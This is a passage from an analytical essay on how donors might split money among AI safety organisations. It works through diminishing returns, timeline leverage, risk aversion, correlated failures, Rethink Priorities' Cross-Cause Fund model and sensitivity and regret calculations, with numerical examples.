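The $1 million example assumed that the organisations had no other secure money. Most organisations do, and a donor's gift then adds to an existing budget. Suppose A already has $4 million for the coming year, B has $2 million and C has $1 million. On the square-root curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to k divided by the square root of the budget:

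```
                    without leverage             with leverage

A  ($4m)        2.28 / 2      =  1.14        3.40 / 2      =  1.70
B  ($2m)        5.28 / 1.41   =  3.73        4.80 / 1.41   =  3.39
C  ($1m)        5.13 / 1      =  5.13        3.28 / 1      =  3.28
```

A donor with $10,000 who ignores leverage should give it all to C. The gift raises C's budget by 1 per cent and lowers the value of the next dollar there by half a per cent, so even after the whole gift, another dollar would do far more good at C than at B. Dividing the $10,000 in the proportions 9, 47 and 44 would do 20 per cent less good.

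With leverage, the whole gift should go to B. Its lead over C is only 3 per cent, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference. Dividing the gift between them would achieve slightly less than giving it all to B.

Whether a donor counts as small depends on these gaps as well as on the size of the gift. Without leverage, C remains the best choice until it has received another $888,000. With leverage, B remains the best choice for only the first $141,000, after which the donor should divide further money between B and C.

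A donor with $10 million should think about final budgets instead of grants. After the grants, the three organisations would have $17 million between them. Without leverage, A's share would be 9 per cent, or $1.5 million, but it already has $4 million, so it gets nothing. Dividing the other $13 million between B and C in proportion to k² gives them final budgets of $6.7 million and $6.3 million, so the donor gives B $4.7 million and C $5.3 million. With leverage, the donor gives $0.3 million to A, $6.6 million to B and $3.0 million to C.

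Whether a donor counts as large depends on the problem. Oehlsen compares malaria treatment in Africa with childhood cancer treatment in the United States, and notes that no philanthropic organisation is rich enough to fund malaria treatment until the next dollar does equal good in both. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving gives too much to treat the value of the next dollar as fixed, but a donor with $10,000 usually can. An exception is a gift to a very small project such as AI Safety Camp, where $10,000 is a fifth of the whole request.

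According to *Concave and convex altruism*, donors who face diminishing returns don't need to coordinate, because each can find the best use of the next dollar independently. That works if they give one after another and can see the current budgets. But if a thousand donors with $10,000 each look at the same figures in November and all choose C, C receives $10 million, and the donors together achieve about 15 per cent less than they would have with the split between B and C.

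A small donor can avoid this by giving late, when the budgets are known, or by asking organisations how much they have raised since they last published a figure. If neither is possible and many others are likely to reason the same way, copying the large donor's split is better. Rethink Priorities suggests working out the best allocation for the whole community and then giving to whatever is furthest below its share. It also advises caution when using its tool for charities within one cause, because the tool assumes outcomes are independent.

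### Minimum budgets and fixed costs

The equal-value rule can fail when the first dollars do little or nothing. Suppose a new project would do 10 units of good with $500,000 but can't start with less, while an existing organisation does one unit for every $100,000. A donor with $500,000 who gives each dollar where it adds the most good will never fund the new project, and will achieve 5 units instead of 10. In such cases the donor has to compare whole budgets.

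In the $1 million example without leverage, A's share is $87,000. Suppose A can't operate on less than $150,000, but follows the square-root curve above that level. The best split with no minimum does 7.71 units of good. Giving A $150,000 and dividing the rest between B and C does 7.67, while leaving A out does 7.36. Giving A more than its share under the formula is therefore better than dropping it, as long as the minimum is below about $318,000.

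Fixed costs are a stronger reason to drop an organisation. If part of A's grant pays for an office and accounts that do no good by themselves, only the rest produces results. Call the fixed cost f, as a fraction of the budget:

```
with A         √( (1 − f) × (k_A² + k_B² + k_C²) )   =   √( (1 − f) × 59.37 )
without A      √( k_B² + k_C² )                      =   √54.20

A is worth funding if  f  <  1 − 54.20 / 59.37  =  8.7%
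```

The limit on A's fixed costs is $87,000, exactly the share A would get if it had none. With leverage, the limit is $254,000. So on the square-root curve, a donor who would have to pay an organisation's fixed costs can leave it out if those costs exceed its share from the simple formula.

For many established organisations, other donors already pay these costs. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* finds that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, would continue with about four full-time staff without the grant. AI Digest, which explains and demonstrates AI capabilities, could turn to Coefficient Giving and wealthy individuals for funding. The Center on Long-Term Risk would also survive, but needs the money to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. A donor can score grants like these by what the expansion would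 achieve and ignore the risk of closure.

Organisations still have to hire whole researchers, but this matters less for a small donor than it seems to. If a salary costs $100,000 and the donor doesn't know how much others will give, a $10,000 gift has roughly a one-in-ten chance of completing the salary. The expected value is about a tenth of a researcher, the same as if the organisation could hire in fractions.

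That reasoning doesn't help a new project with no other donors, where $10,000 towards a $500,000 minimum will almost certainly achieve nothing. *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2007) studies projects with increasing and then diminishing returns. It notes that this pattern is common when the result is a probability, such as the chance that a research project succeeds. Diminishing returns favour spreading a large budget, but when the total budget is below a certain level, the best plan is to put all of it into one project. Minimum costs can therefore be a reason to concentrate a small budget.

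Donors who can't reach a minimum alone can pledge money on condition that others give enough, as AI Safety Camp's supporters did on Manifund. *Concave and convex altruism* also mentions the donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs it. If fifty people put in $10,000 each, each has a 2 per cent chance of directing $500,000. The expected amount each person directs is still $10,000, but the winner can fund a project that none of them could have started alone, and only the winner has to spend weeks investigating the options.

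## Spreading money because of risk or disagreement about values

In the $1 million example, the donor funds three organisations because returns diminish. Many donors would spread the money even if returns didn't diminish, because they don't know which organisation will succeed or which moral view is right. Whether uncertainty alone justifies spreading depends on what the donor wants.

### Expected value

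A donor who maximises expected value multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose $10,000 would certainly do 1 unit of good at one organisation and has a 30 per cent chance of doing 4 units at another. The second grant is worth 1.2 units on average, and an even split is worth 1.1, so the donor gives everything to the second organisation. She would do the same if it had a 3 per cent chance of doing 40 units. Likewise, if she thinks an organisation's score could be anything from 2 to 8, only her average estimate affects her decision.

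Some donors divide their money in proportion to the weight they give each timeline. A donor who gives the period before 2029 a weight of 44 per cent might put 44 per cent of her money into the best organisation for that period, and likewise for the other periods. The table applies this to the earlier donor with $10,000, whose three candidate organisations already have $4 million, $2 million and $1 million. It shows the value of the next dollar, including the counterfactual shares.

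| | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model testing | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| B: policy institute | 2.26 | 4.53 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| C: training programme | 0.60 | 4.80 | 7.20 | 3.28 |
| Weight with leverage | 43.5% | 43.5% | 12.9% | |

With separate bets, A gets 44 per cent of the money and C gets the rest. B has the highest average but gets nothing because it isn't the best in any single period. The separate bets do 24 per cent less good than giving everything to B. They also do less good in each of the first two periods, so they aren't safer if AI comes early.

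### Aversion to making no difference

Donors who split their money often say they are risk-averse. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, point out that this explanation works only for a particular kind of risk aversion. Someone who is risk-averse about how well the world goes has little reason to split a small gift, because the gift hardly changes the overall outcome. Clatterbuck (2024), writing for Rethink Priorities, compares this donor to a millionaire with little reason to worry about a $10 bet.

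Difference-making risk aversion concerns how much the donor herself achieves, compared with doing nothing. A donor with this attitude prefers a grant that will probably achieve something to one with the same expected value but a higher chance of achieving nothing. In one of Clatterbuck's examples, donations to two charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Supporting both charities instead of one raises the donor's chance of making a difference from 50 to 75 per cent.

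Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder, the tool for dividing a budget between three causes, can turn this attitude into a split. One of its decision theories gives extra weight to the worst results. In the usual form of this theory, the score is:

```
score  =  sum over possible results, from worst to best, of
          (gain over the next-worst result) × (chance of doing at least this well)^a

one grant, 50% chance of 10 units        10 × 0.50^1.54                    =  3.44
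two half-size grants, 50% chance each     5 × 0.75^1.54  +  5 × 0.25^1.54  =  3.80
```

If a is 1, the score is the expected value, which is 5 in both cases. If a is 1.54, which Rethink Priorities uses to illustrate slight risk aversion, the donor prefers to split. But if the second charity would do less than 83 per cent as much good as the first, she should give everything to the first. Slight risk aversion therefore justifies splitting only between charities that are almost equally good.

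Users also enter estimates of how quickly returns diminish and how likely each option is to succeed, do nothing or backfire. The tool then searches for the split with the highest score. In the earlier example where maximising expected value means giving everything to existential risk, setting a to 1.54 moves the whole budget to global health and animal welfare. Raising probabilities to this power reduces small ones proportionally more. A 50 per cent chance counts as 34 per cent, while a chance of one in 100 million counts for about one 20,000th of its original value.

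Strict aversion to making no difference may be a reason for a donor to leave AI safety rather than spread money within it, because the chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe is tiny whichever organisation receives it. She can avoid that conclusion by counting a nearer success, such as a company adopting a testing tool, as making a difference. But then she is guarding against the tool not being adopted, which may matter much less to her than the catastrophe.

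### When caution makes the world worse

Greaves and colleagues argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. A risk-averse donor can choose a grant that gives the world worse prospects. Their example is a coin bet, but similar numbers fit AI timelines. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. A steady grant adds 10 units either way, and an emergency grant adds 22 units if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late.

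| Total good in the world | AI comes late | AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| Steady grant | 20 | 10 |
| Emergency grant | 10 | 22 |

The world ends up with 10 or 20 units under the steady grant and 10 or 22 under the emergency grant, with a 50 per cent chance of each outcome. The emergency grant is therefore at least as likely to reach any given level of total good and more likely to exceed 20, so it stochastically dominates the steady grant. Yet a donor who uses the formula above scores the steady grant at 10 and the emergency grant at 7.6, because the emergency grant might make no difference.

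Greaves and colleagues also argue that when many such donors act at once, they can achieve less for their cause than if they had all taken more risk. For example, 1,000 donors might each choose between doing 1 unit of good for certain and an independent 50 per cent chance of doing 2.5 units. At the same level of risk aversion, they all choose the certain unit and together achieve 1,000 units. If they had all taken the chance, they would have achieved about 1,250, with almost no risk of falling below 1,000.

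Clatterbuck replies that donors know far more about what their grants add than about how well the world will go overall, so caution about their own contribution may be a workable rule if they first exclude dominated options. She thinks diversification is probably not dominated, but concedes that the rule may not often be an effective way to make the world better.

Her other reply is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that donors really want their own lives to be meaningful. But Clatterbuck notes that people also object when somebody else moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and that objection isn't about their own lives. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions that avoid some of the problems, for example by not using inaction as the only point of comparison.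 Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, also defends dividing money to avoid risk and ambiguity, where ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown.

The first reply is weaker in AI safety than in global health because it works best when a grant's effect doesn't depend on how well things are going otherwise. Emergency work on AI is useful mainly when things are going badly, so a donor who wants to limit the risk of making no difference will tend to avoid the grants that help in the worst cases. The second reply is a claim about values, and a donor who accepts it should be willing to do less good on average.

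### Organisations that fail together

A donor who still wants to reduce the risk of achieving nothing has to look at what her grants have in common. Suppose she funds five testing groups, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, all five fail 33 per cent of the time. Now suppose their work matters only if AI arrives early, which has a 40 per cent chance, and each group then has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but all five fail 61 per cent of the time:

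```
independent groups         0.8^5                  =  0.33
same early timeline        0.6  +  0.4 × 0.5^5    =  0.61
```

More testing groups could never lower that figure below 60 per cent, the chance that AI arrives late. The donor could do slightly better with only two organisations, each with a 20 per cent chance of success overall, if one can succeed only when AI comes early and the other only when it comes late. The chance that both fail is then 60 per cent.

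A standard formula estimates how many independent grants a set of n similar grants is worth, where r is the correlation between any two of them:

```
effective number  =  n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

five testing groups, r = 0.375      5 / 2.5     =  2.0
twenty testing groups              20 / 8.125   =  2.5
```

Nobody has measured r for AI safety organisations, but payoff profiles give some indication of it. Organisations that score well in the same periods are likely to fail together, even if one does research and the other lobbies. Organisations can also fail together because they depend on the same company's cooperation, the same government or the same large funder. In policy work, one organisation's mistake can damage others. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes this problem as most serious for AI grantmakers, because several groups try to influence policy in the same countries.

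Correlation doesn't lower the expected number of successes, so the five testing groups average one success in both cases. For a donor who maximises expected value, correlation matters only if it changes what the next dollar can achieve, as it does when donors' wealth rises and falls together.

### Donors who own AI shares

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks many of them should diversify their wealth and take more risk with their grants. These donors hold most of their wealth in one company's shares but give only to charities with very strong evidence. He cites a study of about 26,000 US shares since 1926, in which most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills and 4 per cent of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain. When Anthropic staff had a chance to sell some of their shares, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted because staff preferred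 to keep them.

A crash in AI shares would hurt much of the field at once, so a donor who had sold beforehand would have money when it was scarcest. The earlier example, where shares are equally likely to triple or halve, can show how much this is worth if the whole field's funding moves with the shares and returns follow the logarithmic curve. The next dollar is then worth a third as much after a boom and twice as much after a crash:

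```
                        boom                  crash                 average

$1 in AI shares     3 × 1/3  =  1.00      0.5 × 2  =  1.00           1.00
$1 in cash          1 × 1/3  =  0.33      1 × 2    =  2.00           1.17
```

Cash does 17 per cent more good, even though the shares gain value on average. This result depends on how quickly returns to funding diminish. If effect grows with the square root of the field's funding, a dollar in shares does 22 per cent more good than a dollar in cash. A shareholder who expects returns to diminish quickly therefore has a reason to sell even if she doesn't mind risk. A shortage of time after a boom would be another reason to sell.

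Lewars applies to grants a figure from venture capital, where about 4 per cent of investments return more than ten times the money. A donor who makes five independent grants at that rate has an 82 per cent chance of no big success, since 0.96 to the fifth power is 0.82. She would need 17 grants for an even chance of at least one, and 57 for a 90 per cent chance. Lewars suggests giving to funds that make many grants. As a starting point, he proposes putting 70 per cent into a low-risk core backed by evidence, 20 to 30 per cent into funds that tolerate risk, and up to 10 per cent directly into very risky projects. He discloses that he manages a global health fund of the kind he recommends.

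Michael Dickens agreed about the mismatch but asked why a donor should hold a low-risk core at all. He suggested that she could ignore risk and give everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value, or to a few strong candidates. Lewars replied that he hadn't wanted to give extreme advice to donors he knew nothing about. He found Dickens's alternatives defensible but would still recommend several risky grants rather than one.

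Dickens is right about expected value. Five grants with a 4 per cent hit rate produce 0.2 hits on average, and a donor who wants the field to succeed doesn't need to have funded a hit herself. Open Philanthropy's *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking* likewise lists "hits-based giving" among the approaches Open Philanthropy had adopted. This approach accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Lewars's core also has no clear counterpart in AI safety, because no organisation in the field has evidence comparable to that from health trials.

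Still, spreading money may help in practice by keeping donors giving. Lewars thinks most donors who took as much risk with grants as with shares would give up after a year, because failed grants are embarrassing. If a string of failures would make a donor stop giving, a steadier set of grants may do more good over ten years, even if its expected value is slightly lower each year.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

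Disagreement about values is harder to handle than uncertainty about dates. Averting a catastrophe in 2028 and averting one in 2036 both reduce risk, so a donor can average over the two dates. But people don't agree on how to weigh a year of human life against sparing a chicken a year of suffering. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The only AI safety fund among them is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund.

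The launch version of the model estimates each fund's effects in six time periods under eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to more than 500 years away. The risk profiles include plain expected value and ones that discount optimistic scenarios or give extra weight to harm.

A worldview is a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions that turns this grid into one score. It selects a risk profile and sets a value for each kind of benefit, a discount factor for each period, and a reduction for work that an AI catastrophe could make useless. The score is:

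```
score of a fund  =  sum over effects of
                    moral weight × (sum over periods of value × discount factor)
```

The launch version has 14 worldviews, each with a credence, which is the probability the donor gives it, and the credences add up to 100 per cent. Rethink Priorities gives a combined 30 per cent to five worldviews that ignore everything more than 100 years away, partly because the scores are sensitive to any weight on the far future.

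The choice of risk profile can turn a positive score negative. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the AI fund scores about 10^30 on expected value but about −3 × 10^31 under a profile that sharply discounts the best 2.5 per cent of outcomes. The score turns negative because most of the benefit came from those rare outcomes, while the possible harm remains. GiveWell's score falls by only about 1 per cent under the same profile.

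The model then divides an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money to allow for diminishing returns. It repeats this with nine methods of combining worldviews and averages the results, giving more weight to the methods that Rethink Priorities finds more credible. By November 2026 the model used six methods and had replaced the time discounts with separate factors for effects that fade and effects that nobody can judge.

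Two of the methods give very different results for a $10 million budget. Suppose a donor has 80 per cent credence in a worldview that is sceptical of optimistic scenarios and 20 per cent in one that isn't. If the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, because its score under the second worldview is about 10^31, while GiveWell's score is about 20,000. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that such methods can give profoundly different results even when a donor's beliefs and the facts stay the same.

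Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining methods, which treat worldviews as delegates negotiating how to split the money. The standard version, Nash bargaining, raises each worldview's gain to the power of its credence and picks the split that maximises the product of the results. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a billion doesn't change which split is best, so a worldview can't get more money just because its scores are enormous.

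The fund's first distribution was a little over $700,000 (Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*). That is less than one of the model's $2 million steps, but the fund divided it using a split calculated for $200 million. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of a very large donor's giving. This makes sense if the rest of the $200 million follows. Otherwise, the fund is spreading its money partly to avoid diminishing returns that $700,000 is too small to cause.

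### Using the model between AI safety organisations

A donor choosing between AI safety organisations would have to change several parts of this model:

- **Timelines.** The model's periods describe when benefits occur, not when AI arrives. The donor would need to add arrival dates and their probabilities, and divide the next ten years more finely.
- **Worldviews.** Weights for chickens and shrimp rarely affect a choice between two AI safety groups. The worldviews should instead disagree about whether stopping AI is desirable, or whether a good future matters as much as survival.
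- **The AI discount.** The 40 per cent reduction applies only to funds that don't work on AI risk, so it can't separate two organisations that both do.
- **Step size.** AI Safety Camp asked for $50,000, so steps of $2 million are far too large.
- **Interactions.** The model leaves out most effects of funders and grant recipients on one another, including the chance that another donor steps in. Counterfactual shares would have to cover this.

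Better data would matter as much as any of these changes. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities is less confident in its split among catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits, and individual AI safety organisations would be even harder to compare.

The $1 million example shows when the method of combining worldviews would matter. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a technical worldview and 40 per cent in a political one. Under the technical worldview, the testing group and the training programme keep their scores, while the policy institute's score falls to a quarter of its value. Under the political worldview, the policy institute keeps its score, while the other two scores fall to a quarter. The table uses the scores with leverage and the square-root curve.

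| Method | A: testing | B: policy | C: training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worldview controls a share | 30% | 41% | 28% |
| Average the scores | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Average the scores, if the political worldview sees ten times as much at stake | 7% | 87% | 6% |

When the two worldviews use similar units, the choice between averaging their scores and giving each worldview a share of the money changes each allocation by only about 2 percentage points. If the political worldview multiplies all its scores by ten, averaging gives the policy institute nearly all the money, while the split by shares stays the same. Averaging makes sense if the donor thinks the factor of ten is a real difference in what is at stake, and splitting by shares makes sense if the donor thinks it only reflects how each worldview measures value.

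### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used a less formal version of the same idea. Its policy of worldview diversification was to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, such as one focused on people alive today, one that also counts animals and one focused on the long-term future. Each worldview's money went to the best grants by that worldview's standard. Its reasons included diminishing returns within each worldview and the value of keeping expertise in several areas in case its views changed.

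In effect, this gives each worldview control over a share of the money, but the shares are set by judgement rather than a published formula. An advantage is that funders don't need a common unit to compare health gains with reductions in extinction risk. Rethink Priorities objects to dividing money between broad causes first, because the best split changes as particular opportunities become fully funded, and a funder with fixed shares may notice too late.

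Coefficient has one AI team plan for the next few years while others cover a range of dates. This resembles dividing money between worldviews, except that dates are a question of fact. The arrangement makes sense for a funder that gives $1 billion a year, because returns diminish at that scale and staff can specialise. A donor with $10,000 doesn't need to copy either approach. If other donors already fund the worldviews she finds less plausible, she can give everything to the organisation that is best according to her own.

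## Testing how much the recommendation depends on the weights

In the $1 million example, counting leverage moves about $200,000 away from the training programme, C, mostly to the testing group, A. The multipliers behind this shift are guesses that Levin himself doubts. A donor can find out how much they matter by changing one input at a time, finding the value at which the recommendation flips, varying all the inputs together, and working out how much less good the money would do if a guess were wrong.

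### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to vary one input across the range that seems plausible while holding everything else fixed. The table starts from the square-root split with leverage, which gives 25 per cent to A, 51 per cent to B and 24 per cent to C. The ranges are judgements. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Split at the low end | Split at the high end |
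|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier before 2029 | 3 | 1 to 9 | 13 / 53 / 34 | 45 / 44 / 11 |
| Multiplier after 2036 | 1/3 | 1/9 to 1 | 29 / 52 / 19 | 18 / 48 / 35 |
| Share of decision importance before 2029 | 15% | 5% to 40% | 13 / 53 / 35 | 49 / 42 / 9 |
| Counterfactual share of B | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | 41 / 21 / 38 | 20 / 62 / 18 |
| Yearly discount rate | 0% | 0% to 5% | 25 / 51 / 24 | 32 / 50 / 18 |

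Changing the donor's beliefs about timelines mostly shifts money between A and C. The policy institute, B, gets between 42 and 53 per cent whatever those beliefs are, but its share falls to 21 per cent if other donors would have covered more of its work. A donor deciding how much to give B should therefore ask about its other funders before reading more forecasts.

This test misses combinations of changes. Raising only the early multiplier from 3 to 6, or only the early share of decision importance from 15 to 25 per cent, leaves B with a higher score than A. Raising both gives A the higher score. Both changes could easily be right, because someone who becomes convinced that AI is close may also conclude that too few people are ready for it.

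### Break-even values

A donor who can't settle on a multiplier can ask how large it would have to be to change the order. Write e for the early multiplier and keep the late one at 1/3. Before rescaling, the three scores are:

```
A  =  0.75·e + 1.26
B  =  0.48·e + 3.52
C  =  0.09·e + 3.12

A overtakes C when   0.66·e  =  1.86      e  =  2.8
A overtakes B when   0.27·e  =  2.26      e  =  8.4
```

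Levin's multiplier of 3 is only just above the first break-even point. Correcting it for the value of the future, as in the earlier calculation from MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, lowers it to 2.3 or 1.9, which puts C back ahead of A. Forethought also expects money spent on preventing takeover to have the most leverage towards the later end of the next two to ten years. A is therefore about as likely to rank above C as below it, and a recommendation shouldn't put much emphasis on their order.

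B could lose its lead to A without a multiplier of 8.4, which few people would defend. Raising the share of decision importance before 2029 has the same effect as raising the multiplier, because the scores depend on the product of the two. With the multiplier at 3, A overtakes B once that share passes 33 per cent, and somebody who believes the AI Futures Project's November forecasts could easily put it that high. B would also lose its lead if its counterfactual share were below 0.57 instead of 0.8, which is a small error for a number that donors mostly guess.

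Break-even points matter more to small donors, who give everything to one organisation. The donor with $10,000 described earlier is choosing between organisations that already have budgets of different sizes. Her best choice changes from C to B when the early multiplier rises above 2.5. Both corrected multipliers are below 2.5, so under either one her whole gift would go to C.

A break-even point shows where the order of two organisations changes, but not how likely the true value is to lie beyond it or how much worse the wrong choice would be. Near the break-even point, the wrong choice is hardly any worse, because the two organisations are about equally good.

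### Varying everything together

In a simulation, the donor assigns each input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often each organisation ranks first and which inputs had unusual values when the ranking changed.

With only three organisations and a simple assumption about errors, a formula gives the same answer. Suppose the errors in the scores with leverage are independent, can go in either direction, and are typically a factor of two. B is then truly the best of the three 49 per cent of the time, A 26 per cent and C 25 per cent. Choosing at random would find the best one 33 per cent of the time, so the calculation helps, but less than the precision of its results suggests.

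These frequencies shouldn't replace the shares of money, because a donor who maximises expected value needs only the average of each score. Errors that change all three average scores by the same proportion leave the split unchanged.

But averaging can change the answer when the range is lopsided. Suppose the early multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 9, with the middle periods fixed at 1. The correct average is 5, which makes the split 34, 48 and 18 per cent. A donor might instead choose 3, because it is three times 1 and a third of 9, and get a different split. She has to average before rescaling the weights to 100 per cent, because rescaling first would hide how much more is at stake when the multiplier is 9.

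Simulations can also miss rare outcomes that dominate the average. A reader of an earlier cross-cause model from Rethink Priorities pointed out that it drew 150,000 samples by default, although Rethink Priorities had said that work on existential risk would dominate only after billions of samples. If an outcome has a one-in-a-billion probability, the chance of it appearing in 150,000 draws is about 0.015 per cent. A donor who thinks such outcomes matter has to calculate their contribution separately.

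Another common mistake is to draw every input independently. If short timelines also mean higher leverage and less time to hire, independent draws produce many combinations that can't happen.

### How much a wrong guess costs

Regret is the value lost by using one set of weights when another was correct. On the square-root curve, a donor can calculate it from the shares alone:

```
fraction of the best possible value   =   sum over organisations of

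√( share given × best share )

leverage ignored, but Levin's weights correct:

√(0.087 × 0.254)  +  √(0.470 × 0.508)  +  √(0.443 × 0.237)   =   0.96
```

The donor loses about 4 per cent. She loses the same amount if she counts leverage when she should have ignored it, because the formula treats the two sets of shares alike. The table extends the calculation to cases in which all the important decisions turn out to fall in one period, and also includes an equal split and a donor who gives everything to B.

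| Split used (A / B / C) | Weights without leverage correct | Weights with leverage correct | All decisions before 2029 | All in 2029–2036 | All after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leverage: 9 / 47 / 44 | 0% | 4% | 32% | 1% | 4% |
| With leverage: 25 / 51 / 24 | 4% | 0% | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| Equal: 33 / 33 / 33 | 5% | 2% | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| Everything to B | 31% | 29% | 46% | 24% | 45% |

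C's share falls from 44 to 24 per cent between the first two rows, but the loss is only 4 per cent. At the best split, the next dollar does equal good at every organisation, so moving one dollar loses nothing. As more money moves, the next dollar starts to do more good at the organisation giving it up than at the one receiving it. The loss grows with this gap and with the sum moved, so for moderate mistakes it rises roughly with the square of the sum. If the best split between two organisations is 50/50, a 60/40 split loses 0.5 per cent, 70/30 loses 2 per cent and 80/20 loses 5 per cent.

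These percentages measure good done. The equivalent percentage cuts in the budget are larger, because value rises with the square root of the budget. A 4 per cent loss is equivalent to allocating the money perfectly but having $75,000 less of it. A 15 per cent loss is equivalent to having about $270,000 less, and a 32 per cent loss to having less than half of the million.

The largest loss among the three diversified splits is 32 per cent, for a donor who ignores leverage and then finds that everything important happened before 2029. She has given only 9 per cent to A, which does most of the good in that case. Counting leverage halves that loss, but she then does 15 per cent worse than the best possible result if the decisions come late. Someone who mainly wants to limit the worst case could choose 31, 40 and 29 per cent, which never loses more than 14 per cent in any of the three periods.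 No split has a smaller worst-case loss, because A does well if the decisions come early and C if they come late.

A $1 million donor shouldn't spend much of her budget on better forecasts. Knowing for certain which period would contain the important decisions would let her do about 10 per cent more good on average under Levin's weights, and 6 per cent more under the weights without leverage. Real forecasts are far from certain, so they would help less.

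She loses even less by ignoring modest changes in belief. If she keeps the 25/51/24 split when the true share of decision importance before 2029 is 25 per cent instead of 15, she loses 1 per cent. If the true share is 40 per cent, the best split gives A the largest grant, and she loses 4 per cent by keeping the old one.

The $10,000 donor would lose much more good by wrongly choosing B than by wrongly choosing C. Giving to C when Levin's weights are right does 3 per cent less good than giving to B, while giving to B when leverage should have been ignored does 27 per cent less good than giving to C. With the middle periods as the common unit, B is the better choice only if she is more than about 92 per cent sure of Levin's weights, as against no leverage at all. She could easily have chosen B because it ranks first under Levin's weights, without noticing how little she stood to gain.

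Regret calculations cover only the alternatives the donor thought of. The figures in the table are also right only if the payoffs and counterfactual shares are right. If C's graduates would all have entered the field anyway, C's true score is zero whatever the timeline, and every split that funds C wastes that money.

### When returns diminish slowly

The exponent η affects how far an error in a score can move the money. From the share formula, the ratio between two grants is:

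```
x_i / x_j   =   (k_i / k_j)^(1/(1 − η))

so a 1% change in k_i / k_j changes x_i / x_j by about 1/(1 − η) per cent
```

A 1 per cent change in a score changes the ratio of the grants by 1 per cent on a logarithmic curve, 2 per cent on the square-root curve and 10 per cent when η is 0.9. The effect compounds for larger errors. If the donor overrates one organisation by 10 per cent, its grant relative to another's is 21 per cent too large on the square-root curve and 2.6 times what it should be when η is 0.9.

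The value lost rises much more slowly than this. A donor who uses one set of weights when the other is right loses 2 per cent of the value when η is 0.3 and 4 per cent when it is 0.5. At 0.9, she loses 8 per cent if she wrongly ignores leverage and 5 per cent if she wrongly counts it, even though B's grant is $570,000 in one split and $950,000 in the other. When returns diminish slowly, the exact split is a poor guide to how much better one organisation is, and two careful donors with almost identical scores may publish very different recommendations.

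However, a programme whose grant falls from $430,000 to $20,000 because somebody revised a multiplier can't plan or keep its staff. If the change raises the estimated benefit by only a few per cent, a donor who gives every year can reasonably phase it in.

### Cook's study of better timelines

The example covers only how to divide money between organisations. Timelines could matter more for when to spend it, because a funder can't recover money spent too early or make up for lost years by spending late. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model he built with Corlouer to calculate how much a funder gains by correcting its beliefs about timelines.

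Cook compared two AGI forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other, Metaculus's at the time, with a median of 2039. He considered a funder who switches from one forecast to the other, and found the best spending schedule under each. He then used the new forecast to score both schedules by the chance that AGI goes well, discounted for time.

A funder that moves from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to near certainty in the 2027 one, and changes its spending to match, raises this measure by 40 per cent. Moving the other way raises it by 20 per cent. Changing the credence in each forecast by less than 10 percentage points brings little or no gain. Even moving from 40 to 60 per cent makes little difference, because a funder that gives both forecasts substantial weight already has a compromise schedule.

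These gains are larger than any that the $1 million donor in the example could get from better forecasts, partly because Cook studied a complete change of mind. The donor starts with a spread of probabilities, so she has already protected herself against most of the error.

Cook is inconsistent about which funders would gain more from correcting their timelines. In his summary, he says it is those who wrongly expected AI late, but in his discussion of the results, he says it is those who were wrongly confident in short timelines. The overall size of the gains is therefore more reliable than the claim about who gains more. The gains are largest when making AI safe is hard and smallest when it is easy, presumably because a funder facing an easy problem does well on almost any spending schedule. Cook had less confidence in these results than in his earlier spending rates, and he expected the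 gains to be smaller in a version of the model that allows for more uncertainty.

He concluded that funders with either forecast had reason to push for faster spending, because in 2022 the field was spending much more slowly than even the 2039 forecast justified. A donor who finds a recommendation that doesn't depend on her timelines can stop refining them for that decision.

### The weight on the far future

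Some inputs affect a model's results too much for an ordinary sensitivity range to capture. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' May 2026 announcement of its Cross-Cause Fund, a reader asked whether results were very sensitive to the choice between zero and any positive weight on benefits more than 500 years away. Staff confirmed that they can be. The vast majority of the expected benefit of projects that reduce existential risk lies in the far future, so any weight meaningfully above zero gives these projects an enormous score.

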